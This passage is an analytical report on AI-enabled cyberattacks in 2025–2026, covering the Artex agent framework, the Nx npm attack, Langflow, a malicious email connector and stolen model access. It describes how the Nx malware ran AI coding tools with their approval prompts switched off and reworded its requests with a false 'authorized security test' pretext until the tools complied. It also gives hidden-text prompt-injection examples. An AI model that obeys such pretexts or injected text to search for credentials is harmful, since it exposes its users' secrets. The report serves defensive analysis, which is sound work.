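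A Chinese security engineer, identified in press reports as Li Puhua, released Artex on GitHub in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that the engineer offered it as a cyberdefence tool and that hackers then adapted it. On 8 October, the engineer posted a statement saying that malicious actors had abused Artex and denying responsibility for their crimes. He later took the code down, but other people already had copies, and the FBI says a commercial version also exists.

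Artex has no AI model of its own. Users can connect it to Claude or GPT, or to cheaper models such as DeepSeek. The FBI attributes the popularity of the DeepSeek models to their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case had used the same pretext on Claude. Anthropic could watch them and shut their accounts, but that is no longer much of an obstacle if an attacker can switch to another company's model.

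The documented campaigns followed quickly:

- An unidentified attacker used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and stole data, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which appeared on 7 October.
- Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group, used it against hundreds of organizations in a campaign involving ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reports that the group gained privileged access in some of them.
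- VAPOR PANDA, another Chinese group, combined it with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).
- Hackers tied to China probably used it to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture. Constantin attributes this to American officials who spoke to the New York Times, and adds that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

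The VAPOR PANDA campaign began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organizations in 14 countries, in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy, according to Red Code's summary of CrowdStrike's findings, *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises. Human operators coordinated the agents, which worked on several intrusions at once.

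A list of 200 targets doesn't require AI, since hackers have long used simple scanning programs to probe thousands of networks a day. The nine confirmed break-ins in the 12 days before CrowdStrike's post are better evidence of AI's effect, although people can match that pace. CrowdStrike counted 198 intrusions by the ransomware gang PUNK SPIDER in 2025, or nearly four a week, compared with about five a week for VAPOR PANDA. The nine are a minimum, and the targets were probably better defended than a ransomware gang's usual victims. The agents made an enormous difference if VAPOR PANDA needed only two or three people rather than forty, but nobody has published the number.

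The FBI says some Artex intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This can't be compared directly with the 29-minute average breakout time, because targeting begins before the attacker gets in, and privileged access may come before or after the move to a second machine. A skilled person can work this fast too, but at three hours per company can attempt only two or three in a working day, while one operator with Artex can attempt many at once.

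Agents can also take on tedious work that skilled hackers could always do but rarely do for every target. The FBI reports that Artex is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old applications, and that its agents have traced which organizations trust each other in order to get in through a weaker partner.

The attacks are mostly familiar. Artex typically tries exploits for known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Meyers told ABC News that the agents haven't come up with new kinds of vulnerability and that "we know how to defend against this stuff".

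AI agents are also noisy. The FBI says the volume of attempts will set off security sensors, though defenders may struggle to keep up. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, whose company Twenty builds offensive hacking tools, said attackers give up stealth and depth for speed. That trade-off makes more sense for a criminal who needs only an afternoon, or for a spy with 200 targets who doesn't mind losing most of them, than for a spy who needs to stay hidden. WARP PANDA, the Chinese group that stayed inside one victim for 22 months, would have gained little from an agent that set off alarms in the first hour.

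### How CrowdStrike's forecasts turned out

CrowdStrike ended its February chapter on AI with several forecasts. They are hard to score because none had a date or a threshold. A couple could hardly have been wrong, such as the forecast that attackers of all skill levels would "almost certainly" continue to use AI.

CrowdStrike's most important forecast was that sophisticated groups were "highly likely" to continue developing the ability to run autonomous operations. They did so faster than the wording suggests. Meyers described VAULT PANDA's agent in early September, a little over six months after the report came out, and CrowdStrike's post on VAPOR PANDA followed at the end of October. By 13 November the FBI was warning that criminals and governments were using Artex "prolifically", in Greig's paraphrase. On the same day Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that such frameworks had gone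 from experimental use to sustained operations "with minimal human intervention".

The claim that attackers had not adopted agents at scale was therefore out of date within eight months. It may well have been correct when CrowdStrike wrote it, but an agent's commands can look much like a person's or a script's, so CrowdStrike could have missed some early cases.

CrowdStrike also expected AI to give sophisticated attackers speed and effectiveness "at scales previously unattainable". The evidence for greater scale is good but incomplete. Several campaigns hit hundreds of organizations, and American officials think AI most likely let the hackers who breached government agencies carry out several intrusions in quick succession. The published numbers don't rule out that a large team of people could have done the same without AI, though attacks on this scale probably now take fewer people.

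CrowdStrike's predictions about unskilled attackers were less accurate. In February it stressed how often they make mistakes. It expected sophisticated groups to use their resources and ability to advance agentic attacks, and did not predict that a free toolkit would make a working agent available to everyone else within six months. By October it was warning about low-skilled hackers, and in December Meyers said that the capability "has been outsourced" and that a would-be hacker now needs only the intent.

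Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) had raised a related problem in June in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They mapped a year of AI-enabled attacks onto a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and the patterns challenged the assumption that groups are more dangerous if they are technically sophisticated or use a wider range of techniques. If a harness supplies the techniques, a group can use many of them without being skilled.

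Still, CrowdStrike was right that careless attackers make errors. More than 1,600 Artex consoles were open to anyone on the internet, although some may have belonged to researchers or legitimate testers. Meyers's remark about intent goes too far as a general rule. Intent is not enough to break into a well-defended bank with a tool that mostly tries known flaws, though it may be enough against a target that hasn't installed last year's updates.

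The last forecast was that hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, would "likely" become less of a constraint, so people would have to check less of the output. Attackers do seem to have less to check. The FBI says Artex requires minimal human interaction once a user has set the objectives. But no investigator has published error rates for agents in real intrusions, so it isn't known whether the models make fewer mistakes or attackers have found mistakes easier to tolerate.

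The second explanation is plausible. In the 2025 campaign, a false report of a secret document wasted an operator's time because someone had to read the document to discover the error. A false report of a working password wastes much less time if the agent tries the password and moves on when the login fails. An attacker with hundreds of targets can use an agent that is often wrong, as long as the agent can tell when it has got in.

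## The malicious prompts found at more than 90 organizations

CrowdStrike announced in its press release that adversaries were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations". The number almost certainly comes from a single attack in August 2025, by someone CrowdStrike hasn't identified, though the wording sounds like dozens of separate attacks on companies' AI systems.

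The number comes from a paragraph in the full report about tampered copies of Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test software. CrowdStrike "responded to more than 90 customers" whose systems were running the attacker's code. That code contained prompts for AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, in case the victim had one, and was meant to steal credentials and cryptocurrency, the same targets the press release mentions.

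### How the attacker got control of Nx

Nx's makers publish it on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, and people install it about 6 million times a week. npm accepts new versions from anyone who holds the publisher's token, a kind of password for programs. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's post-mortem, explains how the attacker stole that token. The team's security advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), adds a timeline precise to the minute.

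On 21 August 2025 the Nx team added an automatic check on the titles of proposed code changes. The check pasted each title into a command line, so any commands in a title would run. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the check the next day. But it remained in outdated parallel copies of the project's code on GitHub.

On 24 August the attacker proposed a change, apparently to one of those copies, with commands in its title. The commands ran with the project's permissions and started Nx's publishing process with an altered script, which sent the token to the attacker. Nothing in either account suggests that the attacker needed AI for this.

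The first tampered version appeared on npm two days later, at 6:32 p.m. New York time. The attacker published 19 versions of eight packages over about two hours, according to *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025). A user reported the problem at 8:30, the team noticed at 9:58, and npm removed the tampered versions of the main package at 10:44. The tampered versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried, but npm installs packages without one.

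### What the code did on a victim's machine

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, and the attacker put the malicious code in that script. Some victims had never used Nx but had an extension called Nx Console in their code editor. When they opened the editor, the extension fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number, and this ran the malicious code.

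Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, took the code apart. It worked roughly like this:

1. On Windows it quit at once. On other machines it copied the environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords for other services.
2. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, which programmers run in a text window and which can search files and execute commands. If it found one, it started the tool with a prompt and with options that turn off the usual requests for permission.
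3. The prompt asked the tool to search the machine for promising files, at first mainly cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and to write their locations in a list.
4. The code took the user's GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary commands.
5. It opened the files on the list and copied their contents. Then it created a public repository, or project folder, in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded everything there.

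The code also changed settings so that opening a new command window would try to shut the computer down. This is odd for code meant to steal, because victims would notice.

The AI tool only had to come up with search commands and list the files it found. Ordinary code then opened the files and sent them off, so CrowdStrike is a little imprecise when it writes that the code used AI tools to generate commands to steal credentials and cryptocurrency.

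The stolen data were encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who came across a repository could read them. GitHub disabled the repositories after about eight hours, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), an early account by the cloud security company Wiz. If the code didn't find a GitHub token, it uploaded nothing.

### How often the AI tools complied

The code uploaded the AI tools' replies along with everything else, so researchers could see how the tools responded on victims' machines. The two main analyses are Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, based on more than a thousand cases, and one by GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked passwords on GitHub.

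Many victims had no AI tool to misuse. Wiz found at least one on roughly half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on 33%. Where the code did find a tool, it usually failed to get the list. In GitGuardian's data, it succeeded on 95 of the 366 systems where it tried, or 26%.

GitGuardian suggests that many tools refused, and some replied that they wouldn't help collect credentials. Wiz's breakdown suggests that ordinary failures played a larger part. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time and Gemini less often, but almost a quarter of Gemini runs failed because the tool stays inside the current project's folder by default. Some users had run out of credit or had a broken login. In some cases, Claude still required the user to approve the option that skips approvals. Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

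The attacker kept rewriting the prompt during the evening. McCarty, who heads research at the software security company Safety, found four wordings and tried each with Claude and Gemini on a Mac.

| Wording | What it asked for | Claude complied | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Files linked to cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 0% | 100% |
| Second | Text files, for a supposedly authorized security test | 100% | 50% |
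| Third | Text and configuration files | 20% | 0% |
| Fourth | Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

Claude refused the first wording every time because it openly asked for wallets and private keys. It accepted the second, which used the same pretext as the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case, and listed 181,071 files. The third failed mostly because the tools wouldn't search outside the current folder, a problem the attacker could have found by testing the prompt once. McCarty concluded that the attacker was testing prompts live on victims and that the prompts weren't very effective.

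These percentages come from a few runs on one computer. The 20% is two successes in ten, and McCarty gives 50% for the fourth wording on Gemini but describes two successes in five, which is 40%. Wiz also found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals on victims' machines, whereas in McCarty's test Claude never refused when it was mentioned. Both findings can be true because a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Wiz's data are the better guide to how often the tools refused in practice.

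### What the theft would have achieved without AI

Most of the damage would have happened without the AI tools. Wiz found that more than 2,000 distinct secrets, meaning passwords, tokens and keys, had leaked publicly from more than 1,700 users. The AI tools picked out more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct secrets that still worked, or less than one for every 200 files.

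That is under 5% of Wiz's total. The share is higher if only working secrets are counted. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets, about 1,100 of them still valid, and 100 would be about 9% of those. A few of the extra secrets could have been expensive, since most were keys to AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, the target of the first prompt.

The worst consequences came from the GitHub tokens, which the code took without AI. On 28 August somebody began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 11,168 valid secrets in them, about ten times as many as in the first wave. Wiz told The Hacker News (2025) that it couldn't confirm this was the same attacker. Anyone could have copied the tokens while they were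 public, and almost 90% of them still worked more than a day after GitHub took the repositories down.

A later break-in followed the same route. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers who went from a developer's machine to full control of a company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours. According to Google's summary, language models automated the credential theft and the move into the cloud, although the summary's heading describes the AI assistance only as "attempted". *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (Divergent, 2026), a forum post that links the case to Nx, reports that the intrusion started with a developer's GitHub token. If the Nx code collected that token, it did so with an ordinary command.

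An ordinary program could also have done the file search. The first prompt spelled out which folders to search and which file names to look for, so a few lines of code would have run the same search on every machine, including those without an AI tool, with no risk of refusal. Wiz thinks the attacker used AI for its flexibility and novelty, which might help the malware get past security software, though using AI also gave it more ways to fail. For this attacker, the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits. AI would make more sense if the tool reliably read the files and kept only the valuable ones.

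### What the number 90 counts

CrowdStrike counted customers whose systems were running the malicious code. A customer could be in the count without having an AI tool on any affected machine, in which case the prompt was never run. "Responded to" also doesn't mean that every customer lost data, because CrowdStrike may have stopped the code in some cases before it uploaded anything.

If each of 90 customers had one affected machine, and the machines resembled those in GitGuardian's data, about 30 would have had an AI tool, and about eight of those would have produced the list. By Wiz's figures, about 45 would have had a tool, and the AI search would have led to stolen files at no more than 22 customers, because it worked in under a quarter of cases. The true numbers may be higher, because customers with many programmers were more likely to have a tool somewhere. CrowdStrike could probably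 work out the numbers from its own records, but it hasn't published them.

Ninety is much too low as a count of the attack's victims, though. About two thirds of the 480 accounts that Wiz found in the second wave belonged to organizations, which makes roughly 320, and most of them presumably weren't CrowdStrike customers. Many victims didn't know about the theft because the stolen data often sat in an employee's own GitHub account, where the employer couldn't see it. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, the vast majority were hearing about it for the first time. CrowdStrike's sensors were useful because they could detect the code running on the machine.

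CrowdStrike's own marketing dropped the careful wording about 90 customers. The report's download page claims that "90+ organizations had legitimate AI tools exploited". The executive summary (CrowdStrike, 2026) says the same of "more than 90 organizations" and blames "adversaries", although the report describes only one unidentified attacker. MeriTalk (2026), a news site covering government technology, then reported that adversaries had exploited more than 90 organizations by manipulating AI tools. This implies that the attacker got in through the AI tools, but the attacker's code was already running before it looked for one.

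The attack probably isn't part of the 89% figure, incidentally, because CrowdStrike hasn't linked it to any group.

### Why this was not prompt injection in the usual sense

Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it acts against its user's wishes. Suppose the bookkeeper at the furniture importer asks an AI assistant to summarize an emailed invoice. The invoice contains an instruction in white text to forward her last fifty messages to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. Because the assistant can use her email account, the attacker gets the messages without having access to her laptop.

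In the Nx attack, code already running under the victim's account started the AI tool and entered a request, much as the victim might have done. The code didn't need the tool's access, because it could already open nearly any file the user could. The instructions weren't hidden in a document that the tool could have treated as untrusted, and little except the request itself showed that something was wrong.

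Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, has a better name for this, "living off the land". Security people use that phrase for attackers who use trusted programs already on the victim's machine, as CHATTY SPIDER did with Quick Assist. The second wording of the prompt, which claimed the test was authorized, was also an attempt to override the model's restrictions, which CrowdStrike calls a jailbreak.

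The report doesn't treat the Nx case as prompt injection, although CrowdStrike's definition, which includes any crafted input that makes a model behave in unintended ways, could be stretched to cover it. The report describes Nx in the part about attackers using AI for technical work. It covers prompt injection three pages later, under threats to AI systems, with a phishing email as the example. There it says that attackers "have begun experimenting" with prompt injection and that the techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale. CrowdStrike could hardly have written that if it thought prompt injection had just succeeded at more than 90 organizations. In the foreword, though, George Kurtz writes more loosely of adversaries "injecting malicious prompts".

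The two kinds of attack call for different defenses. To guard against the invoice, the importer needs an assistant that doesn't follow instructions in documents, or one that can't send email without approval. The most useful measures against the Nx code come before any AI tool is involved, such as waiting a few days before installing new versions of packages, or keeping passwords out of environment variables. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, sells a check that enforces such a wait. Its default of two days would have been long enough to avoid the tampered versions of the main Nx package, which were available for little more than four hours.

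### "Prompts are the new malware"

CrowdStrike (2025) used this slogan before the *Global Threat Report* came out, in its 15 December 2025 release launching Falcon AIDR, a product that screens the prompts going into AI systems. The company's president, Michael Sentonas, repeated it in an interview for CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response*. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, made the same comparison in IT Brief New Zealand while predicting a surge in prompt injection. In the release and in Zaitsev's remarks, the prompts were hidden instructions that hijack an AI system.

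In February CrowdStrike opened the first highlight of its press release with the slogan, directly above the 90 organizations. The Nx attack is poor evidence for it. The malware was a fairly ordinary JavaScript program that contained a prompt. The program would still have stolen the environment variables and tokens without the prompt, and somebody could still have made thousands of private repositories public. The prompt needed the program to deliver it to an AI tool.

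The prompt was also less reliable than malware usually is. A search program with the same instructions does the same thing on every similar machine, but the prompt's results depended on which tool the victim had installed, whether the subscription was paid up and how the model happened to respond.

The slogan still has some truth to it. A request in plain English replaced search code and worked on some machines, and security software that scans for malicious code may well miss a sentence like that. Prompts can also do harm without any malware on the machine when AI agents read email and web pages on their own. That would be a good reason to monitor the instructions AI tools receive, and CrowdStrike could have argued for it without the Nx figure.

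Falcon AIDR went on sale almost four months after the attack. If it had been running on the affected machines, it might have blocked the request for a list of files. The script would still have stolen the GitHub tokens unless something stopped it, which is the job of the ordinary security software CrowdStrike has sold for years.

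## Attacks on AI platforms, agent tools and model accounts

CrowdStrike argues in its February report that attackers have misused AI tools, as in the Nx attack, and have also started attacking AI systems themselves. By August, CrowdStrike was calling AI "a tool, a target, and a force multiplier".

The evidence that AI is a "target" comes from attacks that have little in common. Hackers broke into AI software through a flaw, published a fake connector for AI agents, gave misleading text to an AI email filter, and stole other people's paid access to models. These are all attacks on AI systems in some sense, but only the misleading text exploits how language models work.

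### The flaw in Langflow

Langflow is a free program for building AI agents with little coding. A company might use it to connect a language model to its customer database and run the resulting agent on a server, which then needs access keys for both the model and the database.

Langflow has a function that checks user-written code. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code to this function without logging in, and a carefully written request made the server run that code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record of the flaw, credits the discovery to Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. It classifies the flaw as missing authentication, a category that isn't specific to AI software.

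The record came out on 7 April 2025. Five days later, the security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026). CrowdStrike writes that numerous attackers have used it since April 2025 to keep access to servers, access credentials and install malware. The operators of the Cerber ransomware used it to distribute "hundreds of ransom notes". Ransomware often leaves a note in every folder it encrypts, so hundreds of notes could come from an attack on a single server.

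To see what attackers wanted from Langflow, Reiter and colleagues put deliberately vulnerable servers online and watched two break-ins. One attacker used a newer flaw to get in eight days after the researchers set up the decoy, and installed a remote-access tool and a program that collects credentials. The other used the 2025 flaw in April 2026, a year after its disclosure, and later used the server to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and scan for more victims. The attackers were after keys and computing power, which many other servers also have, and neither seems to have used Langflow to run an AI model.

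In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described a more unusual attack by an operator it calls JADEPUFFER. The operator entered through the same 2025 flaw, and a language model then ran the whole extortion attack, moving from the Langflow server to the intended target. JADEPUFFER later returned with ransomware that destroys trained AI models, which Sysdig says can cost more than $500,000 each to train. Unlike Monero mining, this ransomware attack targets AI specifically, but backups protect trained models just as they protect other files.

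### What the exploitation records show

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. CISA added the Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025 and set a deadline of 26 May for fixing it. The entry includes the product's name, a description of the flaw and a field for ransomware use, but not the attackers' identity, the number of organizations they broke into or the number of servers still vulnerable.

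The ransomware field was listed as "Unknown" in September 2025, which meant only that CISA hadn't confirmed any ransomware use. By August 2026 it had changed to known use, according to a copy of the feed in Premiere PC's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*.

Several records of one flaw may also rest on the same investigation. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, an entry in another US government database, repeats the official record's description word for word and takes its exploitation dates from CISA, so it is not a third independent confirmation.

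Reiter and colleagues list 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, 11 of them first recorded as exploited in 2026. CISA's catalogue included only six of the 12, one of them added five months after VulnCheck listed it. Attackers have very probably become more interested in Langflow, since a rise from one flaw to 12 is hard to explain otherwise. But VulnCheck was also looking harder. It set up its decoys in 2026, while researching attacks on AI products, and one of the 11 flaws has an identifier from 2024. In September 2025, one of the 1,414 entries in CISA's catalogue was for Langflow.

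Counts of attempts are also hard to interpret. The security company TrendAI ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 through July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit the code-checking function. VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts across three flaws. The totals depend on how many decoys each company ran and for how long, and one scanning program can hit the same decoy every hour. Decoys show that attackers are trying to get in and what they do once inside, but not how many real companies lost anything.

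Calculating a break-in rate requires the number of real servers at risk, and estimates differ widely. In August 2026, Reiter and colleagues saw "hundreds" of vulnerable Langflow servers online. Two months earlier, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) had estimated that a single flaw left about 7,000 exposed, because Langflow's default settings log in anyone who requests access. If attackers had broken into 70 servers, the rate would be 1% if 7,000 were at risk but 14% if 500 were.

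The growing list of exploited flaws can't show whether running Langflow has become more dangerous without the number of instances exposed at each date. CrowdStrike's intrusion counts likewise can't show a change in risk without its number of customers.

### The false Postmark connector

An AI agent needs a connector to send email. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and programmers call them MCP servers. Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, offers one.

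In September 2025 a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the registry involved in the Nx attack, began stealing email. Postmark says it had no part in the package and had never published its connector on npm. According to the security company Koi, which exposed the theft, a developer had copied Postmark's real code from GitHub and released it under the same name. The early versions worked properly, but in version 1.0.16 the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every email, including any password resets and invoices, to an address he controlled.

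Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It also estimated the server's reach, though it openly described the estimate as guesswork. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi assumed that a fifth of those were in active use, which gave about 300 organizations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 a day.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September and puts total downloads at just over 1,643. That is barely more than a week of downloads at Koi's rate, so the connector seems unlikely to have been the long-trusted tool Koi describes. This figure barely changes the estimate of victims, because a fifth of 1,643 is still about 330.

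The assumption that a fifth of the downloads were in use at separate organizations is weaker, because automated systems also download npm packages and one company may download the same package many times. If the share was only 2%, there were about 33 victims, sending 330 to 1,650 emails a day. Koi had no count of the emails that reached the developer, so either estimate could be right.

The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version.

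The agent wrote an email and handed it to the connector, whose ordinary code added the extra address, so the developer didn't have to fool a language model. The developer could have stolen just as much by putting the same line of code in an email program with no AI. But agents make such theft easier to miss, because they can send hundreds of messages that nobody reads first. They also give whoever writes the connector a great deal of access.

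Attackers can also plant a connector on a server they have broken into. CrowdStrike caught an attempt on one of its decoys to exploit AI server software by adding a malicious MCP server to its configuration. This connector was meant to read the software's environment variables, which often contain keys, and send them to an outside address.

### Poisoned packages for AI developers

In June 2026 the North Korean group STARDUST CHOLLIMA tampered with at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI software. According to CrowdStrike, the group added a malicious npm package to them as a dependency, so npm would automatically fetch it for anyone who installed one of the affected packages.

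CrowdStrike's press release described the 131 packages as "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks", but Mastra is one framework divided into many packages. The figure also doesn't measure the number of victims, because one developer might install a dozen of the packages for one project, and a rarely used package might have reached nobody.

The same group had compromised Axios, a widely used package for making web requests that isn't specific to AI, in March. In a larger case, the criminal group ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day, harvested credentials and moved into cloud systems. CrowdStrike doesn't describe those dependencies as AI software. The Mastra attack looks like part of a broader campaign against programmers, who now install a lot of AI packages.

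CrowdStrike calls the AI ecosystem the next "software supply chain battleground". That may turn out to be right, but the case would be stronger if AI packages made up a larger share of poisoned packages than of all packages people install.

Another North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies in January and February 2026 through an AI-based code editor. The group prepared realistic project folders, mostly on GitHub, with commands hidden in the settings files. When a developer opened one, the editor's terminal or task runner ran the commands without asking for approval. CrowdStrike cites this as one of the most sophisticated examples of "AI Supply Chain Compromise". In its description, however, the harm comes from a feature that runs a project's commands automatically, and the editor's AI plays no part.

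### Hidden text in a phishing email

Prompt injection is different because it targets the model. CrowdStrike gives one reported case, in which attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts incoming mail.

Suppose the furniture importer uses a language model to filter out scam emails. A phishing email could contain hidden text, as the invoice did, stating that the security team has already checked the message and that it should go straight to the inbox. If the model classifies the email as safe because of that text, the filter lets it through.

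This can work because the model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Langflow could fix its flaw by requiring a login, but no equivalent patch exists for a model that has to read text from strangers.

The inconsistent results that CrowdStrike reports are to be expected. The sender usually doesn't know which model the filter uses or what instructions it has, and rarely finds out why an email failed. Hidden text is itself suspicious, and a filter can look for it with a simple rule. Many filters also check the sender and the link, which the hidden paragraph doesn't change.

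A technique that works inconsistently may still be enough for a criminal. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 emails and the filter stops 99% of them, so 100 arrive. If adding hidden text lets through 1% of the emails the filter would have stopped, another 99 arrive, nearly doubling the total.

It is unclear how often anyone has tried this. CrowdStrike doesn't name the attackers or the filter, or say whether the email got through. Prompt injection doesn't appear in its August report's chart of the techniques it saw most often from ATLAS, the catalogue of AI-related attacks. The technique may be rare, or it may be hard for CrowdStrike to see, because a sensor on a laptop records programs and connections, not how a mail filter processed an email's text.

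### Stolen access to AI models

Cloud providers bill customers for their use of AI models. Someone who steals a customer's key can use the models at the customer's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking.

In November 2025, attackers tampered with 690 npm packages to spread ShaiHulud, a program that steals credentials and copies itself. To see how criminals use such credentials, CrowdStrike built a decoy cloud environment and left the keys to it in a public GitHub repository. One intruder looked through the accounts and then tried to call a Claude 3 model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. Access and usage limits can differ by region, so trying several improves the odds of finding one that works.

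A decoy has no legitimate users, so the intruder was almost certainly malicious, and the choice of command shows an interest in the model. But CrowdStrike describes only "one instance" and doesn't say how many intruders found the keys or what the others did. It classifies the test as hackers' own use of AI rather than as an attack on an AI system, though it fits both categories about equally well.

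CrowdStrike's August report has a much bigger case, from May 2026:

1. An attacker got hold of a long-term key to a company's cloud account and tested what the account could do, using trial commands that change nothing.
2. The attacker tried to call an AI model and received errors. One of them said that the company hadn't filled in a required form about its intended use.
3. The attacker created temporary credentials, gave the session a name that made it look like an ordinary login, and attached an administrator policy.
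4. The attacker then probably logged in to the provider's website, and submitted the form.
5. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, before the provider's limits cut the flow to a trickle.

According to CrowdStrike, the temporary credentials had the same permissions as the stolen account, which suggests that the account was already very powerful. SiliconANGLE's report that the attacker raised a stolen identity to administrator level is therefore probably not quite right. The attacker needed a key and a completed form, and did not need to exploit a weakness in any AI model.

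The requests varied in length, called various models and often contained errors, as one would expect from many unrelated users. CrowdStrike concludes that most of them probably came from the attacker's customers and were passed through the stolen account. Other messages, only a word or so long, went mainly to one large model in one region, apparently to check that the service was still up. The activity fits Amazon's finding that Chinese-linked groups were stealing model credentials on a large scale.

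The 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, may not have cost the company much. At $3 per million tokens, 1,000 input tokens per request would cost $600 in total, and 10,000 would cost $6,000. Replies would add to that, while failed requests would reduce it. CrowdStrike reported "large-scale financial and operational impact" but did not give an amount. A slower thief who stayed under the limits for a month could easily have cost the company more.

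CrowdStrike discusses the case under "cost harvesting", which it defines as deliberately running up a victim's bill to cause financial harm. The cost to the victim is more likely a side effect, because a reseller wants to avoid a large bill that would get the stolen key cancelled.

CrowdStrike files 16% of logged techniques under "AI Model Access", a category that includes the use of an AI product or service on its chart. A hacker who pays for his own chatbot subscription could therefore be counted in the 16%, so the figure is not the share of cases with stolen access.

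### Malware disguised as AI products

Some criminals exploit people's interest in AI without attacking an AI system. The groups BRASH SPIDER and COOKIE SPIDER make the malware Doshell Stealer and SHAMOS. Criminals tricked victims into installing it by passing it off as language models such as DeepSeek or as publicity for invented AI projects.

In one SHAMOS campaign, criminals bought advertisements that led to shared ChatGPT conversations. People searching for help with a Mac found what looked like advice and ran a harmful command. The address looked trustworthy because shared conversations open on ChatGPT's own website. The criminals deceived the people searching and used ChatGPT only to host the instructions.

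CrowdStrike distinguishes these cases from the others, noting that they don't directly target generative AI. But they appear in the chapter's section on threats to AI systems, so a hurried reader could count them as further evidence that hackers are attacking AI.

### Which attacks depend on how models work

One way to sort the cases is to ask what would have stopped each attack.

| Case | What the attacker exploited | Main protection |
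|---|---|---|
| Langflow | A function that didn't require a login | Updating the software and keeping it off the open internet |
| postmark-mcp | Trust in a familiar name | Using only the connector that the company itself publishes |
| Mastra packages | Automatic installation of dependencies | Waiting before installing new versions |
| Stolen model access | A long-lasting key | Keys that expire quickly, and low usage limits |
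| Hidden text in email | A model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads | Other checks on the email, since no filter can rely on the model alone |

Only the last row calls for measures that a security team wouldn't have known about in 2015. Products sold to protect AI systems may help with hidden instructions, but a company running an old version of Langflow mainly needs to update it. CrowdStrike more or less concedes this in its outlook, writing that the new threats "are not fundamentally novel" but give companies more to defend.

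Reiter and colleagues explain that such familiar mistakes recur in AI products because companies are adopting the products extremely fast, many are new, and their makers can overlook basic precautions. Langflow also lets users share a project with outsiders over the internet, which gives people a reason to run it where attackers can reach it.

AI does change what an attacker gains from an old mistake. A server that runs agents tends to hold keys to many other systems, and an email connector handles every message that passes through it. A thief can sell stolen model access one request at a time. CrowdStrike's February report also warns that attackers may take over a company's trusted agents and use them as "malicious insiders". An agent with broad permissions would be useful to an attacker who controlled it through either hidden text or a stolen password.

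## What governments and other security firms recorded

CrowdStrike mainly observes its own customers' machines. Other organizations tracked the same attackers using different evidence. Some investigated breaches, one could read the attackers' prompts, and government agencies collected reports from victims. Their records for 2025 show plenty of AI use but little sign that it determined who was breached. The official statements from autumn 2026 describe a much sharper change, mostly without numbers.

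### Breaches in 2025

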